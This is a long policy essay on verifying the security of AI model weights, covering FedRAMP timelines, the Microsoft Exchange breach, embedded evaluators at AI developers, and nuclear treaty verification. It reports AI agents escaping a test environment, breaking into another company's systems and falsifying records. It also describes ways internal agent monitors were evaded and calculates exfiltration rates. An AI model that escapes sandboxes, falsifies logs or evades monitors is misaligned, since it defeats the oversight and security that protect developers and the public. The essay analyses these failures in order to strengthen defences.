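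Assessors must report their findings for each indicator, and the provider must pass these on to FedRAMP unchanged. Assessors must not recommend for or against certification. FedRAMP makes that decision, so it doesn't come from a firm that the provider is paying. FedRAMP can also carry out the assessment itself for services it has prioritized, including some AI services. The pilot rules allowed assessors to advise providers on improving their security and their checks, as long as this didn't compromise the assessment, but an assessor who has advised on a check may be less inclined to find fault with it.

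### One flaw from detection to report

Suppose that on April 1, 2027, an engineer fixing an outage at a 20x Class C provider opens a network connection to a server that processes one agency's files, then forgets to close it. The provider runs its check every three days, and the last one finished a few minutes before the engineer opened the connection, so the provider finds it on April 4.

The provider should evaluate the flaw by April 9. It concludes that attackers could reach the server from the internet and could probably break in, and that a break-in would have a debilitating effect on the agency. That makes it an N4 flaw, which the provider should reduce to N3 or lower by April 13. The provider only needs to close the connection, and a sensible provider would do so on April 4 without waiting for a rating.

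At Class C, the provider should also treat a reachable, exploitable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until it has lowered the rating. The agency then hears about the connection within an hour of the rating. If the provider has a reason not to follow this advice, the agency may have to wait for the monthly report. That report must include when and how the provider detected the flaw, its ratings, each reduction in the rating and the final outcome. It does not have to include the date the flaw began, so an agency could read that the provider found the connection on April 4 without learning that it had been open since April 1.

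In the slowest case that still meets every target, the server is exposed for 12 days. Under the older process, a monthly scan might not have found the connection until May 1, and the provider would then have had until May 31 to fix a high-risk flaw, making the total exposure 60 days. On average, the older timetable allows 15 days before detection and 30 for repair, while the new one allows 1.5 days before detection, 5 for evaluation and 4 for repair. At the card companies' lapse rate used earlier, the share of time in lapse would fall from 13.6% to about 3.5%, with most of the remaining lapse time coming from evaluation and repair.

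This is a large improvement for an ordinary cloud service, but 12 days may still be too long for a server that holds model weights. A thief could copy about a terabyte in that time, even through a connection limited to one megabyte per second.

### What OpenAI's certification covers

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers and put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list. To qualify, a provider had to offer features such as role-based access and guarantee that it would keep customers' data separate and protected. It also needed either enough demand from agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The criteria included nothing about the security of model weights.

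FedRAMP's marketplace now lists OpenAI's service as Class C under the 20x pilot, certified as of January 9, 2026, with one agency authorisation. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets developers build the company's models into their own software, had reached Moderate, the old name for Class C. The January date may be from an earlier stage, because OpenAI had first aimed for the Low level.

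OpenAI still holds only a pilot certification. In the pilot's second phase, participants had to show "significant progress" on the validation rules before FedRAMP reviewed them, so the certification doesn't prove that every check was in place at the start. Will reported on November 3 that the search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules. By then, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certification, and Anthropic had begun the process.

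The marketplace entry does not specify which machines, software and procedures OpenAI's certification covers, so readers can't tell from it whether training systems or model weights are included. That information should be in the Minimum Assessment Scope, which OpenAI makes available to agencies through its Trust Portal.

In its July 2026 compliance matrix, OpenAI lists only two products under FedRAMP, ChatGPT FedRAMP and OpenAI API FedRAMP. They are separate versions of the commercial products, with fewer features and tighter access. *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that customers must send all API requests to a dedicated government address and can't convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace into a certified one. The page does not mention training systems or the storage of model weights.

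Training systems are probably outside the boundary. FedRAMP's scoping rule covers resources that are likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its security. OpenAI says it does not train models on these customers' data, so a training cluster would have no reason to hold any. An unreleased model that exists only on such a cluster would also be outside the boundary.

The boundary probably includes some model weights, because the servers that answer agencies' questions hold copies of the models and handle the agencies' data. If so, the three-day checks and the indicators on access and logging apply to at least some machines that hold the weights of released models. That is more than can be established from the public scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 report, but it remains an inference until someone outside the company publishes the boundary.

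Even for those machines, FedRAMP's priorities differ from those of someone worried about weight theft, because the N-ratings measure harm to agencies. Suppose a provider discovers that a misconfigured account can copy a model's weights but can't open any agency's files. The provider could reasonably rate this flaw N2, which at Class C has a target of 48 days even if attackers can reach the account from the internet and exploit it. An N1 flaw has no target. If someone stole the weights through that account, the provider might not have to report it, because reportable incidents are those that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

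An intruder who reached the weights could often also reach customer data, which would raise the rating and trigger a report. The gap matters most at a developer that keeps weights and customer data well separated, because a thief there could take the weights without accessing the data that FedRAMP protects.

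## What monitoring misses, and the case for evaluators inside the company

A cloud provider could meet every FedRAMP timetable while a spy copies its files. Its scripts would run every three days, its engineers would fix each fault on time, and its dashboard would show no problems. None of this helps if the spy is on a machine the scripts don't cover, is using a valid login, or has altered the logs the scripts read.

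### How a breach stays off the dashboard

A dashboard covers only the machines that send it data. If 990 of a company's 1,000 servers report and all of them are healthy, the dashboard may show 100% because it leaves out the other ten. Some devices, such as the network equipment where the BRICKSTORM intruders hid, can't run monitoring software. Others are missing because nobody added them to the inventory. If one of the ten servers holds a forgotten copy of the model weights, the 100% figure gives little assurance that the weights are secure.

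Companies also tend to measure whatever their tools can count. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read what its internal AI agents do and flag harmful behaviour. Charnock and colleagues noted that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic as unmonitored. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors missed this because OpenAI did not run them on those cybersecurity tests. The 0.1% figure may still have been correct for the traffic OpenAI counted. The company has since extended monitoring to more of its testing. Brundage and colleagues warned that auditors easily make the same mistake by examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

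A spy with a stolen login, or an employee who has changed sides, does things the system allows, so monitoring has to look for unusual behaviour, most of which is innocent. Suppose 500 employees can use the weight servers and each works 250 days a year, for a total of 125,000 working days. One employee spends five of those days copying files for a foreign government. A detection rule flags 90% of such days, but also 0.5% of ordinary ones. Over the year it raises about 625 false alarms and four or five real ones, so roughly one alarm in 140 is real. Analysts who investigate two or three false alarms every working day may stop looking closely. If the company makes the rule less sensitive, a patient thief can copy a little each day without setting it off.

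Finally, whoever controls a machine can usually change its logs or decide which ones to send. An intruder with administrator rights can do the same, so an honest company may unknowingly pass on false data. In the Hugging Face incident, the AI agents falsified some of the records. Outside investigators found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that about another 10% of the agents' activity was missing because machines had restarted or stopped early.

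### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

Several of these problems occurred together in 2023, when hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. A customer discovered the break-in before Microsoft did. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

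The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a digitally signed token, and the mail service admits anyone who presents a valid one. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made the mail service accept it for organisations' accounts too, and so the service treated the hackers as legitimate users.

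On June 15, the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail. The next day, a detection rule they had written themselves and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, for applications behaving unusually. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

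They could do this only because the department had paid for a premium licence. Microsoft did not give the log to customers without one, and few if any of the other victims had bought it. The Board heard that even among organisations that had the log, few analysed it in detail. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log.

Microsoft's monitoring had missed both the theft of the key and its use. The company at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. It realised that they were forging tokens only on June 26, ten days after the State Department's call. The key should have been out of service since March 2021. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after an outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. A simple check on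 the age of each key would have shown the problem two years before the break-in.

The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft gave the engineer a login without detecting that the device was already compromised. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

Other victims had to rely on what Microsoft told them. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on June 21, but logs later showed access on June 6. The department had no premium licence, so it could not check past activity itself, and British investigators had the same difficulty. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of it, but corrected the statement only in March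 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had asked about it repeatedly. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers got the key. The Board said Microsoft had cooperated fully, so even a company that is helping investigators can leave outsiders misinformed for months.

The Board recommended that cloud companies give every customer basic security logs at no extra charge. It also wanted the government to update FedRAMP and create a procedure for special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents.

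Better logs for customers would do little to protect model weights. The State Department could watch its own mailboxes, but an AI developer's customers see only the model's answers. They have no log of who opens or copies the weights, so they can't tell when the developer's monitoring fails.

### Matching checks to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of checks by how quickly things change, with automated monitoring for configurations and periodic assessments for governance. Training runs, new releases and incidents would each trigger a review. They count "security posture", like governance, as slow to change, so auditors would examine both once or twice a year.

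If posture means the actual state of the defences at a given moment, reviewing it once or twice a year is not enough. At the card companies' 2019 lapse rate, a company that restored full compliance at every yearly review would be fully compliant about 56% of the time. Half-yearly reviews would raise this to about 74%, but at least one control would still be lapsed for about a quarter of the year.

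Brundage and colleagues may have meant the slower-changing parts of a company's security posture, such as how many independent layers protect the weights or who is responsible for them. Those can wait for a yearly review, and continuous configuration checks would catch much of the drift in between. But this split works badly for tasks that people have to keep repeating. In Verizon's data, those are the controls companies most often fail to keep up, above all security testing. A script can find a missing patch, but it can't tell whether a manager reads access requests before approving them, and half a year is a long time for such a habit to go unexamined. FedRAMP requires providers to check their procedures every three months, which fits the evidence better.

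The paper also allows for other considerations, such as how much a change affects risk. For model weights, this could justify much more frequent checks than the rate of change alone would. The list of people who can copy the weights might change only a few times a year, but one wrong entry could lead to an irreversible theft, and checking the list daily takes almost no effort.

They also propose that certificates lapse when circumstances change. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, and a material change would flag or downgrade it until an auditor had looked again. For weight security, the conditions might include which clusters hold weights and how many people can read them. A developer that moved weights to a new cluster in July would lose its clean certificate in July, instead of keeping it until the next audit.

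Auditors have not yet agreed on which changes are material. If the threshold were too low, a fast-growing developer's certificate would be under review almost permanently, and customers would learn to ignore the warnings. The method also works only for changes that someone notices. A rule that no signing key may be more than two years old could have suspended a certificate for Microsoft's identity system long before 2023, but no rule could have suspended it on the day the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know the key had been stolen.

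### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can notice depends on access and time. Brundage and colleagues used both to define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and gave rough costs that they described as highly uncertain:

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests of a model through a software interface, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
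| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff from several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
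| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, auditors largely trust the company's statements. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Neither level provides much assurance against spies, because much of the testing concerns how models behave, and on security, an AAL-2 audit is meant to find only "basic security control failures".

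AAL-3 auditors would verify all the important security measures directly and could detect most concealment. But they would still assume that the monitoring works as intended, and Microsoft's monitoring did not. At AAL-4, testers would attack the monitoring and verification tools, and several teams would check the results without relying on one another's equipment. In the paper, this level is meant partly for agreements between rival states.

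### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In 2026, AI developers began to try embedded assessments, which fit none of these levels exactly. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues described the first two assessments.

The first took place at Anthropic in March. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The evaluator found that the monitors covered only agents working through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed any work those agents passed to other agents. A small change could also mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitors skipped it, a flaw METR thought "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Simple tricks fooled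 the monitors even when the evaluator warned them of the attack. Anthropic began monitoring the unmonitored agents within 24 hours of being told about them. A FedRAMP-style report could not have revealed these gaps, because Anthropic did not know about them.

In the pilot, one person examined part of one system. Anthropic had not committed to a second visit, and METR's public account describes no agreed procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to act on a serious finding.

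*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the second assessment, which followed the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from the research group Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could fill gaps in the evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far more than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run, which is within the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

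The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation covered, July 7 to 13, according to Greenblatt (2026), so anything the agents did on July 6 was out of scope. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it.

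In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting an outside team with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying this out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and can work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

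METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this can limit what readers can check. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers learn how METR interpreted it but can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

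OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16 for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this and praised the choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He thought the agreements might satisfy a weaker pledge that companies made in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

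Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, had argued in September that outsiders need this access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which testers can't examine by questioning the finished model. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

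### Resident inspectors in nuclear power and banking

Other industries have hosted permanent inspectors for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. METR's group of six at Anthropic is larger than the nuclear minimum.

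Evaluators inside AI companies have a much weaker legal position than nuclear and bank inspectors. Those inspectors work for the government, and a plant or bank can't ask them to leave or restrict them to one topic. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential too, but a regulator receives them in full and can order the bank to act. When Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, no regulator automatically receives the complete version. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take the most serious unresolved findings to a government body, though they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

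A permanent evaluator closes the gap between visits, can see how people work on an ordinary day, and could examine the developer's logs unannounced. In the inspection games described earlier, hidden inspections kept violations shorter than visible inspections did. But Charnock and colleagues also advise developers to log what evaluators do, in case evaluators misuse their access. Anyone who reads these activity logs can see which records the evaluator opened and when, so the inspections are no longer secret from them. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the activity logs only to a small team that is not itself under review.

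### The costs of embedding

The most obvious drawback is that more people see the company's secrets. Evaluators overhear conversations and notice things outside their remit, which puts algorithmic insights at particular risk. Developers can give evaluators company laptops, forbid them to take copies away, and keep them apart from unrelated work. They can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under such rules could pose less risk in some respects than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

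Every evaluator is also one more person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have full access to the weights. If a developer had reduced the number to 30, giving six evaluators the same access would increase it by a fifth. But the evaluators may not need that access, because they can test many controls without reading the weights.

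Legal risk may also discourage developers from hosting evaluators. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a developer to hand over an evaluator's notes. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that hosts one takes on a risk that a more careless competitor avoids.

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may come to like them and hope to work there. Bank supervisors in the United States deal with this partly by barring certain senior examiners for a year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Evaluators could also rotate, but each replacement would have to spend months learning the developer's systems. Alternatively, colleagues who have never worked at the developer could review the findings.

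Rotation also requires replacements, and few organisations can do this work. METR took part in the first two assessments and now has a team at Anthropic. Evaluators working at a developer's offices have less time to test models before release, and the yearly audits in Illinois will soon need qualified people as well.

### Reviews of weight security

So far, embedded assessments have mostly examined how AI agents behave and how well developers monitor them. Charnock and colleagues proposed extending these assessments to the protection of model weights. They argued that evaluators would need to attack the live security systems, which they can't do through a model's public interface or by reading documents. They suggested starting with fixed-length pilots before moving to continuous reviews.

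METR's pilot at Anthropic came closest to addressing theft of the weights, because an internal agent may be able to reach them and monitoring could help stop it from copying them. Neither the OpenAI investigation nor METR's November assessment was about theft. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI has its four new assessors, so a review of weight security may already be under way, but none of them has a published result showing how well the method works.

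Such a review might begin with an inventory of the servers that hold weights. The evaluator would then ask researchers where they keep copies for their experiments, and might hear about an old cluster that isn't on the list. The evaluator could also compare one day's raw logs from the storage system with the dashboard. Finally, with a senior manager's permission but without telling the monitoring team, the evaluator could start sending a large dummy file out of the network and time the response, which the usual certificates don't measure. If the team took four days to notice, a thief limited to one megabyte per second would already have about 0.35 terabytes.

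The evaluator would probably still miss a spy who used a valid login and behaved like everyone else, or a stolen key that the company didn't know about. But some weaknesses are well known to the people who run a system. An evaluator at Microsoft in 2022 could have asked the engineers how often they replaced their consumer signing keys, and learned that they had stopped replacing them.

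## What continuous assurance between rival states would require

METR's evaluators can question Anthropic's engineers because Anthropic invited them. Inspectors from a rival state would get access through a treaty, and the developer would have good reason to tell them as little as possible.

Suppose the United States and China agree that each will protect the weights of its most capable models to roughly SL4, so that no third country or criminal group can steal a model and undo the agreement for both. Each is then both a verifying state, which seeks assurance, and an inspected state, whose developers the other side checks. AAL-4 describes what auditors would do, but the two governments would also have to settle who sets the rules, who owns the equipment and what happens when it stops working.

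### Seven parts, and where FedRAMP gets them

The two governments would need to agree on a standard precise enough to check. A workable agreement would name specific controls, such as a maximum number of people who can read the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. Requiring "SL4" would not be enough by itself, because SL4 is a forecast of which attackers a developer could stop. Those attackers include the other government's intelligence service, so each government would be asking its rival to confirm that the rival's own spies could be kept out.

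Each state would declare the sites and systems that hold model weights. The verifying state would worry most about undeclared copies. Running a leading model takes many chips, which are hard to hide, but an idle copy of the weights fits on a few drives that are easy to hide.

Measuring whether the controls work would require sensors that both sides trust. Each side would suspect a device that the other had supplied. Arms control specialists often suggest that one side supply several identical units and the other choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

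The data from these sensors must be authentic and complete. A digital signature can show that a record came from a particular device and that nobody has altered it since. If the device also numbers its records, a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence. Neither method shows that the device was attached to the right cable.

The agreement would also need to set a maximum delay between a lapse and its detection, and a way to resolve alarms, most of which will be false. It would need a rule for what happens when the signal stops, because a power cut and a deliberate disconnection look the same from abroad.

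FedRAMP has some version of all seven parts, but it gets most of them from American law and from its power over who can sell to the government:

| Part | Where FedRAMP gets it | What a rival state would have |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Federal rules, which FedRAMP can change on its own | A negotiated text that either side can block |
| Declared sites and systems | The provider's scope document, with legal liability for lying to the government | The other government's word |
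| Trusted sensors | The provider's own scripts, which an assessor tests | Nothing until both sides approve a design |
| Authentic and complete data | Protected logs, and an assessor who can examine how the provider produces them | Whatever the equipment can prove by itself |
| Maximum delay to detection | Fixed intervals, such as three days for machines in 20x Class C | A negotiated interval |
| Resolution of alarms | Required reports and meetings with agencies | Diplomats or a joint commission |
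| Rule for a lost signal | A corrective action plan, then loss of certification | Whatever the treaty allows, including leaving it |

FedRAMP brought a deadline forward by almost six months within days of CISA's June directive, whereas two rival governments could take years to renegotiate a single interval. A contractor that knowingly lies to the US government about its security risks paying three times the damages under the False Claims Act, but a Chinese ministry that lied to Washington would not be taken to court. Better sensors could replace some of this legal power, but they can't make anyone answer a question or repair a fault.

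### Deadlines from bomb-making times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has faced the same problem for decades. It checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to build them, but it cannot compel a state to let inspectors in. It bases its deadlines on "conversion time", an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested the necessary workshops.

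| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals match the conversion times only roughly. A state that diverted uranium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts before the month was over. The IAEA also relaxes some goals for states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. It has commonly extended their three-month goal for spent fuel to a year, because a state with no hidden plant to process the fuel would need longer to use it.

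Inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rely on what they verified earlier. Without it, they would have to measure every container again each time, and monthly inspections would be little use. The simplest seal is a metal cap that closes over a wire threaded through a container's lid. The IAEA photographs the unique marks inside each cap before use and checks them against the photograph when an inspector brings the cap back. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time whenever someone opens the loop.

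IAEA cameras digitally sign their pictures and sit in housings designed to reveal tampering. The interval between pictures is shorter than the least time needed to move the material, so a camera watching a heavy cask can take pictures less often than one watching small cans. With the state's agreement, some cameras and seals send encrypted data to the IAEA, so it can notice a failure before the next visit.

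If a seal on nuclear material breaks while the camera is off, inspectors can often recover by weighing and measuring the material again, because any stolen uranium would be missing from its container. This does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original on the server. An inspector could confirm that the file is present and unchanged but still not know whether someone copied it during the gap in monitoring, and that part of the record could not be recovered later.

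### What the IAEA lost in Iran

A monitoring system can fail in stages even when the equipment works, as happened in Iran. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than the usual safeguards, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. From February 2021 it let the cameras run but withheld the recordings from the IAEA. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment.

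Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But they lost the record of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran was making, and the IAEA later concluded that it could not restore the record. If Iran had wanted to equip a secret plant, nobody outside the country would have known how many machines it had available.

Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA has not been able to check the enriched uranium either. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, so by November 2026 inspectors had missed about 17. Their only recent inspection was at the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September. The IAEA did not know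 the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the strikes began.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about why inspections have not resumed. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it wanted assurance that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned.

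A state that opened its AI data centres could make both arguments. The second would be stronger, because details of how a developer protects its weights would directly help anyone trying to steal them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states can presume it hides a worse one. This gives states a reason to keep the signal running, but applied strictly it would turn every broken cable into a crisis. A rule in steps would work better. The inspected state might have a few hours to explain the outage, then a day to switch to a backup sensor, then three days to admit a joint repair team. The presumption would apply only after that.

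Even a harmless interruption in monitoring needs an end date. The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and still had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The conversion time of a model

A state that steals nuclear material still has to build a weapon from it, whereas a state that steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them. It probably has those chips already, so only the copying takes time. A trillion-parameter model stored in the common 16-bit format takes up two terabytes. A thief who compresses the weights to four bits each before sending them has to move only half a terabyte, though this makes the model somewhat worse.

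| Outgoing connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |

No inspection schedule could be frequent enough for the lower two rows. With a cap of one megabyte per second, though, the two states could derive a deadline much as the IAEA does. The longest time between checks plus the time to stop a leak must be less than the size of the weights divided by the cap. If checks are three days apart and repairs take two days, as in the earlier example, a leak lasts at most five days, just short of the 5.8 days it takes to send out a compressed copy. If checks were monthly and repairs still took two days, a leak could last 32 days, so the cap would have to be below 0.2 megabytes per second to stop the same copy from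 getting out.

The cap would have to apply to all the sites together. If four data centres each hold a full copy and each has its own cap, a thief with access to all four can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in a quarter of the time.

This calculation fails if the thief or a careless engineer removes the cap, because the copying time then drops from weeks to minutes. Checking the cap more often hardly helps. A safer device would close the connection whenever it fails or loses contact with its monitor. It would then enforce the rule for a lost signal physically, without relying on a diplomat to react in time. The developer would have outages as a result, which could be expensive if the same connection also serves customers.

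A theft can't be undone, but learning of it still has some value to the other state. Its government could stop assuming that only two countries have the model, and hurry to repair software flaws that the model might find. The agreement might therefore set a deadline of hours or days for lapses that make theft possible, and a deadline of weeks for reporting a theft. The second would also be hard to meet, since spies in Mandiant's cases typically went undetected for months.

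### Thirty inspectors at a missile factory

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors around the clock. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same. Satellite images could not reliably show which type was leaving the plant in a closed canister.

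From 1988, under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the missile factory's gate day and night, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, patrol the perimeter, X-ray part of each missile as it left, and look inside a small number of canisters each year. This let them check whether banned missiles were leaving the factory, but they could not go inside and see how the Soviet Union built its missiles.

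The arrangement survived disputes. In early 1990 the two sides argued about how the X-ray machine should operate, and several missiles left unscanned before the dispute was settled. The treaty had created a commission for such problems. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

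For model weights, the network connection is the equivalent of the factory gate at Votkinsk. A monitor on that connection could count outgoing data without reading it, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk measured canisters without studying the missiles' design. But the inspectors had to check only large vehicles, whereas a drive that holds a whole model fits in a pocket. The inspected state's own guards would have to search staff, and the verifying state would need a reason to trust those guards.

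Votkinsk is also an imperfect precedent because the inspectors were looking for something the host might want to hide. A state that breaks an agreement on weight security usually harms itself first, because its own model is the one at risk of theft. It is more likely to cheat by spending too little on security or concealing an embarrassing break-in than by arranging the theft of its own weights. However, it could give the weights to an ally and claim they were stolen.

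### What the AI verification proposals cover

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements are mostly about how states use chips. They usually treat the security of model weights as something verification must not weaken.

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence that a state is following the rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on equipment. Security features inside chips could record what the chips do, taps could intercept data passing between them, and sensors could measure, for example, their power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The equipment would run continuously, and the human sources could report at any time.

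Verification between rival states is meant to establish which models, data and code a state has used, without exposing them to theft. A network tap might show that a data centre ran only the training job its owner had declared, but that would be little evidence about whether an employee could steal a copy of the trained model. Whistleblowing carries over to checking security more easily, because an engineer who knows that the second person required to approve requests never reads them could report it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues were unsure how effective whistleblowers would be, since that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

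The equipment is not ready, and Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around the layers that use it until research makes substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and send sensitive calculations to a separate data centre that both states had checked.

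The central political problem has been called the "transparency-security tradeoff", meaning that a state may become less secure by revealing enough to prove that it is complying. Negative claims are also harder to prove than positive ones. For example, a state can use records to support the claim that it ran a particular training job, but it would find it harder to prove that nobody has copied its weights.

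The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, comes closer to addressing weight security. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification describes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering, "audit security" and install cameras for continuous monitoring. States could start almost immediately with existing technology, though they would have to agree to let foreign inspectors in. MIRI also suggests that states might be able to monitor every copy of a deployed model if they could secure the weights in a small number of data centres. The rest of the agreement would then depend on weight security, because nobody can monitor a stolen copy.

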